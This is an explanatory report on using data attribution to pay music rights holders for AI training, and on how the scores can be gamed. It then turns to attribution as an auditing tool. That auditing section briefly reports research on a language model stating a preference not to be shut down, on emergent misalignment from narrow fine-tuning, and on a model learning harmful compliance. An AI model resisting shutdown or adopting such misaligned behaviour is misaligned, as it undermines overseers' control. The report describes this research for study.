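Rights holders can also raise their payments by registering copies of a song, which takes much less skill. In the example with songs A, A' and B, the owner of A receives a Shapley payment of 3. If she registers a second copy of A, the 6 previously split between A and A' is split among three interchangeable songs, at 2 each. She then collects 4, the owner of A' drops from 3 to 2, and B's owner still receives 4. With nine copies of A in total, she would collect 5.40.

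*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes the same problem with two identical sellers. Each receives half the money, but if one registers a copy of its data, that seller's share rises to two-thirds. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying never reduces the copying owner's total Shapley payment if works have diminishing returns and copies add no value. As the number of copies grows, that total approaches what the original would be worth on its own, which is 6 for song A.

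*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which one party's total payment rose as it added copies of its data, while the honest party's payment fell. Replacing model accuracy with a different value function removed the gain from copying.

Another option is the Banzhaf value, which averages the value a work adds to every combination of the other works, counting each combination equally. Han and colleagues proved that a first copy doesn't change the copier's total under this rule. In the example, the owner of A still receives 3, but the owner of A' receives 1.50 instead of 3, and the payments add up to only 8.50. If the scheme scales them up to the full 10, the copier receives about 3.53 and so gains from copying.

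Leave-one-out payments give owners no reason to register duplicates of their own works. If the owner of B registered a second copy as a separate work, her payment would fall from 4 to 0. But a rival could do the same to her by registering a close imitation of B.

These calculations assume that copies don't change the model, but a real model that trains on a song twice will usually learn it better. Adding a second 9 to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 raises the mean from 5 to 6. The combined influence estimate for the 9s rises from 1.33 to 1.50, and their true effect on the mean rises from 2 to 3. In a large dataset, one extra copy barely changes the weights, so each copy scores about as much as the original did. Adding up the scores would nearly double the owner's payment.

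### Writing pastiche for royalties

A musician could also write new songs that imitate the songs that earn the most. This would probably work best in a scheme that pays for resemblance, because a similarity search can't distinguish an original from a good imitation. Anyone with a music generator could produce and register large numbers of songs in popular styles.

Imitation is a less reliable way to raise an influence score, because resemblance was a poor guide to influence in Deng and colleagues' tests. A model that already predicts a style well should also predict a pastiche of it well, so the pastiche would have a small gradient. Gradient-based royalties might therefore encourage musicians to submit unusual music. Under the Shapley value, though, someone who closely imitates a work could still take half of the original writer's money.

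A scheme can't simply ban pastiche, because copyright doesn't protect a style and many musicians imitate others without trying to game a royalty. There is also little evidence on how much pastiche would earn, since Wang and colleagues altered existing works rather than writing new ones.

### Defences and their gaps

Paying by catalogue removes the gain from registering duplicates, but only if the attributor scores the catalogue as a single unit instead of adding up separate scores for each song. A catalogue with two copies of A then still has a Shapley value of 3. An owner could still split a catalogue between two accounts, so the scheme would have to check who controls each one. Collecting societies may be well placed to do this because they already have membership records.

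Developers can also remove duplicates before training. Audio fingerprints find exact copies, and embedding searches find many close ones, but a determined copier may still avoid detection. *Adversarial attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) describes altered songs that fooled a simple song-identification model and also worked well against online detection systems. Those systems have probably changed since then. A stricter filter would catch more copies, but it would also remove legitimate covers, remixes and live recordings.

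Using several attribution methods helps only if the manipulation doesn't affect them all. In the Dartmouth study's strongest setting, the authors' share would still have fallen from 72 cents to 43 if the TRAK and LoGra results had been averaged. In one of Wang and colleagues' digit experiments, altered images earned 1.9 to 2.9 times their original share whether the attributor used Shapley values, influence functions or TRAK, and the contributor didn't need to know which.

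A similarity search might complement a gradient method because it ignores the model's weights. A developer couldn't lower its scores through further training unless the output also sounded different. But similarity and influence scores often differ even when nobody has manipulated them, and averaging them would make it unclear what the royalty pays for. It may be more useful to investigate when the gap between the two scores changes suddenly.

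Fixing the model version would stop a developer from showing the attributor a different model from the one that made the song. But the Dartmouth attributor already had the right model, so this wouldn't have prevented the authors' losses. The attributor could instead use a copy saved before the further training, but that copy didn't make the song, and the choice of copy could change who gets paid. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and even change sign during training, and confirms this in a toy model.

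Giving the calculation to a third party makes it harder for a developer to report false scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) proposes ways to check somebody else's scores without recalculating them. The checker estimates how accurately the best possible set of scores could predict the results of retraining, then compares the proposed scores with that standard. The checker needs the same number of retraining results however many works there are, but halving the permitted error can require eight times as many results.

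A third party that checks only the calculation would miss manipulation during training. Yadav and colleagues suggest that developers could provide cryptographic proof that they trained their models honestly. Such a proof would reveal a secret change to the weights, but not one the developer had declared as ordinary further training. They also suggest checking whether the model has reached a minimum of its training loss. Large models often haven't, so this test could also flag honest developers.

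A tester could expose the problem by retraining the model if they repeated every stage, including the further training. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, they would find that leaving out 9 changes the weight by 5, while the influence function predicts a change of only 0.33.

Keating and colleagues argue that researchers should test payment rules by assuming that developers, authors and users all follow the rules while pursuing their own interests. In their experiment, the developer keeps any money attributed to free works. If the developer instead had to pay a fixed share of its revenue to the 15 authors as a group, moving credit to the free works would not save it money. But it could still favour a catalogue it owned, and rights holders would have as much reason as before to raise their scores. The parties would also have to negotiate the fixed share, since the scores would no longer determine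 it.

A contract could require random checks in which an independent tester retrains a small version of the model without a chosen catalogue. If the check showed that the catalogue's owner had received too little under the scores, the developer would make up the difference, and nobody would have to prove that it had trained its model to reduce royalties. The checks would work better for large catalogues, because a small catalogue's effect could be hard to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

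## What the schemes now in use measure and pay

STIM's September 2025 licence for Songfox requires attribution. The developer pays once for training and again for the music its model generates. STIM splits the training payment equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide the payment for generated music according to how much each work influenced that music. Where attribution isn't reliable enough for this, STIM will instead set the shares by how the developer used the works in its training data.

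### STIM's two payments

Suppose a licence covers 100 works, and the developer pays $1,000 for training and $1,000 for generated music. Each work earns $10 from the training payment. A work credited with 6% of the influence on the generated music earns another $60, or $70 in total. If STIM uses the fallback, and the developer used all the works equally, the same work earns $20 in total. The owner therefore needs to know who decides that attribution is unreliable and on what evidence, but STIM's public explanation gives no threshold.

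STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested". It will initially require monthly attribution reports from developers so that it can evaluate the technology. The reports could show whether the same works rank first for every song, or whether shares jump from one month to the next. They can't show that the shares are right, because checking that would require retraining the model. CISAC was more confident in its launch announcement, promising revenues "auditable in real time". An auditor could check that the payments match the reports, but it would be harder to check that the reports match the works' real influence.

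STIM's *License for AI services* requires the developer to use an attribution provider that STIM has approved, and to report which recordings and compositions influenced the generated music and how much. The licence covers one version of a model, and any retraining or further training requires a new one. If STIM rechecks the scores each time, that rule could limit the kind of further training that cut authors' royalties in the Dartmouth experiment.

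Users may put their generated songs on streaming services, but use in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film needs a separate agreement. The developer must also ensure that generated music doesn't reduce the royalties paid for ordinary music. These two terms are hard to reconcile because Spotify divides royalties by share of streams, so each stream of a generated song leaves less for everyone else unless generated songs bring in new subscribers.

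The licence is still small. STIM included only writers and publishers whom it had asked individually and who agreed. It started with recordings from Cora Music, its subscription music subsidiary, and wants to test the model in practice before expanding the licence. In May 2026 its members voted to create a separate category for AI rights (STIM, 2026). Since 1 June, STIM has needed a member's approval for each work before including it in a future AI licence. Members can also withdraw from the category and manage those rights elsewhere.

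Developers pay a mix of licensing fees and revenue shares, according to CDO Magazine, but the rates don't appear to be public. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the fee depends on the number of works and the size of the developer's business. This may describe how STIM sets the total, since STIM itself promises an equal split. The article also noted that STIM's licence was too new for examples of payments, and STIM doesn't seem to have published a figure for a first payment since then.

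### Sureel's patents

Sureel's founder and a co-inventor patented a method that measures influence during training. *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024) describes a server that trains a model on a chosen creator's works and adds up how much those works influenced the model. The server records the total in a "static attribution vector", a list of the creators' influence on the finished model. When the model generates something, the server decides whom to pay based at least partly on this list.

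A static list applies the same shares to every output. If a country singer's share is 60% and a techno producer's is 40%, then under the list alone the singer would also get 60% of the money from a techno track. The phrase "at least in part" allows an adjustment for each output, and Sureel would need one to provide the reports that STIM wants. Influence recorded during training can also depend on the order of the works, as it did with the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The patent's abstract gives no formula for influence, and Songfox's system may not work this way.

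*Generating Music, Paying Musicians* concluded that the STIM licence could not help artists who wanted money from Suno or Udio, because developers have to build Sureel's technology into training and those two companies had trained their models without it. Attribution may not always require that integration, however. Patent Leaderboard's *Tamay Aykut* lists a second patent, granted in May 2025, for "output-based attribution". An undated web page from Sureel describes a product for images that needs the training set, the user's prompt and the generated image. The product encodes the training images in advance, then returns a percentage for every creator.

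This sounds closer to an embedding search than to an estimate of what would happen if the developer removed a work. It could work on a finished model, but only if the developer handed over the training set. Its percentages could also differ considerably from those of the method in the first patent, so a contract that names Sureel without identifying the method doesn't specify what the royalty measures.

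### Warner's purchase of Sureel

In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, whose registry holds millions of music assets. According to the announcement, Sureel creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into component parts, then traces how AI models use those parts. The announcement includes no test results to support this description. Warner promised that Sureel would continue as a "standalone platform" for the whole industry, but didn't explain who could change the scoring method or whether Warner's staff could see other companies' scores.

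STIM's licence requires "neutral, third-party" attribution, according to its launch announcement. Warner is a record company and a music publisher with more than a million copyrights, so it would be among the largest payees in almost any broad scheme. Suppose Warner's works deserve 20% of a $10 million pool, paid in proportion to scores. If the method scores them 10% too high, Warner's share rises to 21.6%, and it gains about $157,000 at the other owners' expense. The choice of damping, normalisation or cut-off could cause such a bias without anyone cheating. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary errors were so large that an outsider would have had little hope of noticing a bias of 10%.

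Warner probably has little at stake in STIM's current licence because the repertoire is limited. The conflict would matter more if the licence expanded or a large developer adopted Sureel. In August 2026 Warner, Universal and Sony also joined a $76 million investment in Stability AI, the developer of Stable Audio Open (Dina, 2026, *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*). If Stability used Sureel, Warner would own part of the company making the payments, all of the company measuring them, and one of the catalogues receiving them.

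Some independents seem willing to accept the arrangement. In July, after the Warner deal, Sureel and Symphonic's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock "Fair AI" Licensing Revenue* announced a partnership covering the artists, labels and managers who use Symphonic, a distributor. Collecting societies also belong to the people they pay, but no single member owns them. Sureel could answer much of the concern by letting an outsider test its scores on retrained models. This would expose a large bias regardless of who owned the company.

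### Musical AI, SOCAN and Soundverse

SOCAN's agreement with Musical AI is at an earlier stage than STIM's licence. According to Hypebot, Musical AI examines a generated song to identify the licensed music that influenced it, and scores recordings and compositions separately. Separate scores would be an advantage because they could replace the four-to-one split borrowed from streaming. Hypebot compares the resulting report to a split sheet, the document in which co-writers record each person's share of a song.

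A split sheet records the shares that songwriters agreed on, whereas Musical AI has to estimate shares. If its percentages cover only licensed music, they will add up to 100% even when the model learned a good deal from other material. Before any royalties are paid, the two companies will explore how to obtain consent, measure contributions and report them.

SOCAN is suing Suno in Canada's Federal Court over the songs that Suno generates and streams to Canadian users, not over the copying involved in training (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe*, 2026). If the case ended in a licence, SOCAN would have to decide how to divide the money, and Musical AI could not trace influence inside Suno's models without Suno's cooperation.

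Water & Music groups Soundverse with Musical AI and Sureel as start-ups that promise to track influence at the model level. This describes what Soundverse sells, but it is unclear how the company tests its scores or converts them into payments.

### Suno's revenue share

Suno leaves the division of the money to its partners. On 9 September 2026 it launched its v6 models with Warner, BMG and Believe, a distributor that also owns TuneCore, a service for self-releasing artists. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that Suno would share "a portion of our revenue" with the partners from launch day, and that they would work out how to distribute it (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026)). Suno hasn't disclosed the percentage. For an artist on a partner label, the payment is

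artist's payment = Suno's revenue × partners' share × label's part of that share × artist's part of the label's money

Suppose Suno earned $100 million and shared 20% with its partners. If one label received 30% of that share and gave an artist 0.01% of what it received, the artist would get $600. The last two percentages affect the payment as much as Suno's rate does, and a label could set them by streaming figures, the number of tracks supplied or attribution.

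Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that its artists and songwriters would share in Suno's subscription revenue, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Warner could use Sureel to divide that money, although Kyncl doesn't mention this in his note, as Axios reported it. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, is more sceptical and sees labels being paid now while artists wait for a product that doesn't exist yet. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, describes that product as a set of experiences built around individual artists, who can opt in and are paid if they do. Believe has also promised to compensate artists who consent, but gives no rate or formula in its announcement.

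Constantin points out that Suno doesn't reveal which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. Brody said Warner decided which music to hand over, and the training data includes nothing from Universal or Sony. Without a list of the training works, artists can't tell whether the model learned from their songs, and outsiders can't run an attribution method or even calculate an equal split.

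Brody also argued that many of the things that improve Suno's models are not training data, such as research, design and data on which of the two versions of each generated song users prefer. If he is right, rights holders have a weaker claim to a large part of the revenue. But he works for the company that pays them. Suno could test his claim by training a small model without the licensed music.

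### Equal splits and negotiated prices

Under a pro-rata scheme such as LANDR's, an owner who provides 50 of 1,000 tracks receives 5% of the money, whatever the model generates. Anyone with the list of tracks can check this share. The parties still have to agree whether to count tracks, which favours short pieces, or minutes, which favours long ones.

A developer can also agree a price before training starts and pay it once or every year, as Drew Silverstein of SourceAudio advocates in Brown's article. This arrangement suits SourceAudio's business, which is selling access to datasets. According to SourceAudio (2025), its programme draws on more than 14 million songs, and its customers include ElevenLabs and Musical AI. A dataset that large leaves little money for each song. If a developer paid $1.4 million for all of it and SourceAudio passed on the whole sum in equal shares, each song would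 earn about 10 cents.

Equal shares also give owners a reason to supply their weakest music. If a little-known B-side earns the same as a hit, a label loses nothing by supplying the B-side instead, and may prefer to sell the hit separately. A negotiated price can avoid this, since the developer can refuse to pay much for a catalogue of B-sides, but a single songwriter has little bargaining power.

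### A levy on AI models in Europe

Individual deals also leave out most of the people whose work developers use. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from a European think tank, would replace many of these deals with a collective payment. A company that sells access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund, wherever it was based or had trained the model. Research and the free release of open models would be exempt until somebody sold access to the models.

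Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A smaller fixed share would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and others that maintain public content. Creators couldn't sign away their claim. The scheme wouldn't need attribution scores, but the societies would still need a rule for dividing their share, and could use existing figures such as stream counts.

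In return, rights holders would lose the right they have under current EU law to reserve publicly available works from commercial text and data mining. They could keep works out only by putting them behind a paywall or another access control. Whether music on YouTube could be kept out may depend on whether the site's protection against downloading counts as an access control. Universal and Sony already accuse Suno of bypassing that protection. Open Future does not specify the size of the shares or several other details. It consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs but takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

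The table sets the schemes side by side. "Unclear" means that public descriptions leave the point open.

| Scheme | What sets the shares | Who calculates them | What triggers payment | What has been paid | Public evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM and Songfox | Equal split for training, influence for generated music | STIM, using Sureel's reports | Training, then revenue from generated music | No figure apparent | No retraining test apparent |
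| SOCAN and Musical AI | Influence, for recordings and compositions separately | Musical AI would supply the scores | Not yet settled | No royalty system yet | None given with the announcement |
| Soundverse | Influence on the model's output | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Suno v6 | Each partner's own rule | Labels and distributors | Suno's revenue | Sharing began in September 2026, amount undisclosed | No scores to test |
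| LANDR | Share of the dataset | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No scores to test |
| SourceAudio | Negotiated price, then share of the dataset | Developer and SourceAudio | Training | Unclear | No scores to test |
| Open Future's proposal | Collecting societies' rules | Collecting societies | Sale of access to a model in the EU | Nothing, as it is only a proposal | No scores to test |

### What attribution would add

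The best argument for attribution is that it could pay rights holders according to how much their works contribute and how much people use the results. Suppose two songwriters each supply ten songs, and one writer's songs shape most of the music that subscribers play. Accurate attribution would earn that writer more than an equal split would. It could also give owners of distinctive catalogues a reason to license them.

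Some arguments for attribution are really arguments for sharing revenue. Venable argues that a one-time buyout can't remain the normal deal, because rights holders should earn more as AI services grow and should be able to revisit the terms as uses change. A fixed share of revenue would let their earnings grow without attribution, and a short contract would let them renegotiate.

Flat and pro-rata payments are cheap to run, and a songwriter can predict and check them, but they can be unfair even when calculated precisely. Replacing an equal split with noisy attribution scores doesn't necessarily make it fairer. In Zhang and colleagues' model, fixed fees are the better choice as long as scores are as poor as those they measured. STIM's mixture seems a sensible compromise for now. The training payment gives every included work something, and the fallback means STIM doesn't have to base payments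 on scores it doesn't trust, provided it is willing to reject them.

### Questions to ask before signing

Even a deal that promises payment can leave the main terms open. In late November 2026, Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) noted that questions about royalties, consent and creative control remained after the AI company Sonilo agreed to pay artists on Symphonic's roster for training. A rights holder considering such an offer could ask:

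- What exactly earns money: supplying a work for training, influencing a generated song, resembling one, or being chosen by a user as a reference?
- What percentage of which revenue goes into the pool, and what does the developer deduct first? If the model also learned from works that are free to use, does the developer keep their share?
- If a label or distributor receives the money, what rule will it use to pass it on, and when?
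- Which attribution method will the attributor use, and can it change the method or settings without the rights holder's agreement?
- Has anyone tested the method by retraining a similar model without whole catalogues, including some as small as this one? The attributor should be able to show predicted and measured effects, with the errors.
- Who owns the attributor, who pays it, and does it or its owner also receive royalties from the pool?
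- Who can declare the scores unreliable, and how will the scheme divide the money if that happens?
- Is there a minimum payment? A songwriter who can't afford an uncertain income may do better with a smaller guaranteed sum.
- Can an independent auditor see the list of training works and the exact model, as well as the payment records?
- Does the licence cover one version of the model or all future ones, and what happens to a trained model if the rights holder later withdraws a work?

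## Using attribution to audit which data shaped a model

The methods used to calculate royalty scores can also help explain a model's behaviour. A developer might want to know why its chatbot started giving dangerous medical advice after an update, or a regulator might ask why a music generator keeps writing racist lyrics.

Auditing is easier than setting royalties in one important way. A royalty scheme needs a score of the right size for every payee each time it bills, while an auditor may need only a short list of suspect examples. Someone can then remove or change those examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Suppose 30 of the 100 highest-scoring examples really caused the behaviour. A scheme that paid all 100 equally would send 70% of the money to the wrong people, but an auditor could delete all 100 and lose only 70 harmless examples.

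| Error in the scores | Effect on a royalty | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is ten times too large | None if payments are proportional, a tenfold overpayment at a set rate per unit | None |
| One source's scores are too large | Its owner takes money from the others | The source crowds the list, but retraining can clear it |
| An important source scores near zero | Its owner gets too little | The auditor may miss the cause completely |
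| Sources that can replace each other all score near zero | Their owners get too little | Removing one changes nothing, so a real cause can look innocent |

Audits are also rare enough to justify methods that are too expensive for billing. Based on Choe and colleagues' figures, EK-FAC costs about $177 per output, so scoring 50 examples of a dangerous behaviour against a billion tokens of training text would cost less than $9,000.

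### From a strange answer to a list of suspects

The auditor first chooses a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of 500 medical questions that get dangerous answers. The auditor then scores the training examples for their influence on that behaviour, reads the highest-scoring ones, removes or changes them, retrains the model and measures the share again. For comparison, a second model is retrained with randomly chosen examples removed, as in Dai and colleagues' test.

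Grosse and colleagues did the first half of this procedure on large language models in 2023. One of their models, with 52 billion weights, generated an answer stating a preference not to be shut down. Many of the passages that most influenced that answer were science fiction or articles about AI, which suggested that the model was imitating such texts. For a much smaller model, the top passages mostly shared phrases with the answer. The researchers didn't retrain the large model without the influential passages, so imitation remained a hypothesis.

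One weakness of scoring the data against a single answer is that the answer also contains words unrelated to the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended a black-market weapon to somebody seeking revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When the researchers grouped the training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest.

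Their method replaces the answer with a concept. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction, v, that separates the activations for malicious text from those for ordinary text. The dot product of v and a text's activations then measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence uses the gradient of this measure in place of the gradient of the answer's loss:

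change in the concept if example i is removed ≈ g_conceptᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / n

A negative result means the example strengthened the concept. For the revenge answer, the top topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. These look more relevant, and removing the top topics before retraining reduced the malicious behaviour more than removing those that ordinary influence functions chose.

A much faster version, called Vector Filter, skips the gradients and measures how strongly the concept is present in each training example. It finds examples that display the behaviour, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

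### Tests on planted and real data

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with seven and eight billion weights, on four datasets. Half of each dataset consisted of objectionable opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice or wrong solutions to maths problems. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

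Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered these scores in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, and the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout. Vector Filter was competitive when the bad examples resembled the behaviour in question, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, presumably because incorrect maths doesn't resemble evil behaviour.

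Harmful examples are easy to find when they make up half of a dataset, but an auditor is more likely to face a few hundred among millions. The researchers' second test was closer to this. They fine-tuned a model on real conversations, of which roughly 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. A model trained on only the 5% of conversations that it rated safest still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

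That result is useful to a developer, but the filter discarded 95% of the conversations, and the test doesn't show which of those caused the increase. The increase was also small on a scale of 100.

An auditor may choose which method to use first based on speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting preparing the inverse Hessian. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and 13 and a half days with Concept Influence. An auditor could run Vector Filter on every example and then Concept Influence on those that still look suspicious, although the maths result shows that the filter could discard the real cause.

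Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an audit of a problem that arose unintentionally. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the language model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used the model's activations to flag the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the harmful compliance.

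### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

Other attempts have gone less well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which removing high-influence examples or giving them more weight often worked little better than doing the same to random ones. Luo's team (not the one that modelled payments to creators) asked whether the problem was the examples identified by influence functions or the use of deletion.

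One study examined whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer, such as how long until AI takes over the world. For four open models with one to seven billion weights, it used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their effect on this behaviour. It took equal-sized groups from the two ends of the ranking, usually changing 2.5% of the data at a time. One of the examples ranked as helpful asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer explained that she was fictional.

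The researchers then retrained each model with the selected examples deleted, counted twice or given new answers. The new answers were either refusals or the opposite of the original answers. Every run used the same starting model and data order, and the researchers made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the same examples moved the behaviour in both directions, generally by much more than rewriting random ones did. For one model, however, rewriting the supposedly harmful examples didn't produce the largest final change.

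A follow-up experiment on refusing harmful requests measured the difference. The table covers examples that influence functions predicted would make the seven-billion-parameter model refuse more. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test how a model handles harmful requests, and higher scores are better. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak: influential / random | HarmBench: influential / random |
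|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.779 / 0.793 | 0.816 / 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.784 / 0.763 | 0.825 / 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 / 0.795 | 0.859 / 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 / 0.346 | 0.416 / 0.631 |

Counting the influential examples twice slightly lowered both scores, when it should have raised them. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random examples. Rewriting them to refuse worked better, but it also cut the model's XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, which the researchers attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. Rewriting them to comply did great damage, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples the same way did almost as much.

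Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to change a model even when deleting training examples has little effect. This is useful to a developer repairing a model, but it is weaker evidence of where the original behaviour came from, because rewriting an example shows the effect of the new answer. To learn the effect of the old answer, an auditor has to remove it, and doing so revealed very little in these experiments.

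Dai and colleagues found clear effects from removing high-influence sentences, but they trained their models from scratch. A fine-tuned model starts with what it learned earlier, so it may keep a behaviour after the matching fine-tuning examples are removed. Nearly every example may also contribute a little to the behaviour. An auditor who deletes the suspected examples and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the dataset played no part.

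### Testing whether a work was in the training data

Rights holders often ask first whether the developer used their work at all. The developer may have used a work even if removing it would change nothing, as with the near-duplicate songs A and A'. A song can also shape a model without being in the training data, for example if the data includes hundreds of cover versions of it.

Membership inference uses a model's predictions to estimate whether a work was in its training set. Training lowers the loss on the works in that set, so an unusually low loss on a work suggests that the model was trained on it. Some tests use perplexity, which expresses the average loss per token as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of 0.7, for example, corresponds to about two choices.

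A simple song has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. A better test therefore subtracts the loss from that of a reference model known not to have trained on the song:

membership score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

The tester then picks a threshold above which a work counts as a member. The error rate depends on the model, the length of the work and how often it appeared in training. A long text that appeared hundreds of times is much easier to detect than a song that appeared once among millions. The comparison works also have to be similar. If all the known non-members are recent releases, the test may only be separating old songs from new ones.

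Even a modest rate of false alarms can make a test's results unreliable. Suppose a test flags 60% of the works that a model trained on and 5% of those that it didn't. A record label checks 1,000 songs, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so 43% of the flags are wrong, and it misses 40 songs that the developer used.

Planted marker texts offer better control over false alarms. A publisher writes 1,000 random sentences by the same procedure, picks one at random, hides it on its web pages and keeps the other 999 private. A model that was not trained on those pages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published sentence the lowest loss of all 1,000. This holds for any such model because the publisher picked the sentence at random.

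The rate of missed cases is harder to control. A marker sentence that appears once may leave no detectable trace, while the developer's duplicate filter could remove one repeated on thousands of pages. Markers also can't help with works that developers have already copied. A musician could hide a random melody in new recordings as a marker, but listeners might notice it. Both tests need the model's loss on a given work, which a public music service doesn't normally provide.

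### What the Munich court accepted in GEMA v. Suno

The Munich Regional Court had to decide whether versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" (LG München I, judgment of 31 July 2026, 42 O 763/25). GEMA had access only to Suno's public service. The judgment is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS.

Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the songs, so the court didn't need membership inference, which tests whether a work was in the training data. It could compare the outputs with the songs directly. The court noted that when the training data are unknown, researchers use measures such as perplexity to see how certain a model is of an output.

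GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, such as "Latino Pop", but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities with elaborate prompts and that lyrics shape a tune. The court disagreed, reasoning that the same words can fit completely different melodies and that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer the model towards a particular result.

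GEMA entered 338 prompts for the six songs, ranging from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so the 176 prompts could have yielded 352 recordings. For each song, GEMA submitted the one output that showed the copying most clearly.

The court ruled out coincidence because the outputs were long and complex, matched the originals closely and came from simple prompts. Suno had not argued coincidence. The judges listened to the recordings in court and compared transcriptions of the notes. Both sides submitted expert reports, but the court refused Suno's requests to appoint its own expert. It also dismissed Suno's argument that the model was too small to store its training data, because the case concerned only six songs.

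This seems to be strong evidence that the model memorised the songs, although picking the closest of 352 recordings makes a chance resemblance more likely. GEMA could have measured that risk by generating the same number of recordings from the lyrics of songs released after Suno finished training. If none of them came close to the melodies of the real songs, coincidence would be an even less plausible explanation.

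GEMA lost its claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand because of the repeated attempts. It had to prove that users could get the songs when they chose, and the court held that a user who might need up to 176 attempts couldn't. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing versions of the six songs, but it hadn't submitted them. It still won on a broader right to communicate works to the public.

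The court didn't have to decide how much each song had contributed to the model, and the evidence it had couldn't have shown that. A model may reproduce a song because the training data contained many copies of it, while learning more general skills from music it never reproduces.

### What an outside auditor can see

Much depends on what the developer is willing or obliged to share.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
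|---|---|
| Public service only | Prompt for copies, as GEMA did |
| The model's loss on chosen works | Run membership inference and marker tests |
| Training data | Look up a work, match text and search for similar works |
| Data and final weights | Use influence functions, Concept Influence or unlearning |
| Saved checkpoints, data order and training settings | Follow an example's effect through training |
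| All of these and enough computing power | Remove or rewrite examples and retrain |

The auditor needs this material for every stage of training. Problems can start during preference training, as in the OLMo 2 case, and a developer can shift the scores through further training. Checkpoints from before and after each stage would show when the behaviour appeared, which could rule out most of the data before anyone calculates a score. Several of the audits above were possible because the developer of OLMo 2 publishes the model's training data as well as its weights.

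Commercial developers may refuse to hand over such material, but an auditor could work on the developer's own computers under a confidentiality agreement. Courts can also order secrecy, and LG München I issued three such orders during the Suno case. Its judgment requires Suno to report how much it used four of the six works and what it earned from them. Those figures would help GEMA calculate damages, but GEMA couldn't run an attribution method with them.

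Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The template for this summary includes a section on data collected from websites. A summary could reveal that a developer scraped a video site, but a songwriter would not know whether her songs were among the files. A model that only makes music may also fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

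Suno argued that a developer who publishes the summary has done everything copyright law requires. LG München I rejected this, holding that the summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights and doesn't replace a licence.

California's AB 412, in the version that the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used, and would let rights holders ask them directly whether their works were included. Critics, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that small developers couldn't comply, because there is no complete register to check a large dataset against, and that the burden would favour the biggest companies. The objection seems weaker for recordings, since an owner could supply a fingerprint for the developer to search for. But even a perfect reply would show only whether the developer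 used a work, not how the work affected the model.

### Royalty records as audit evidence

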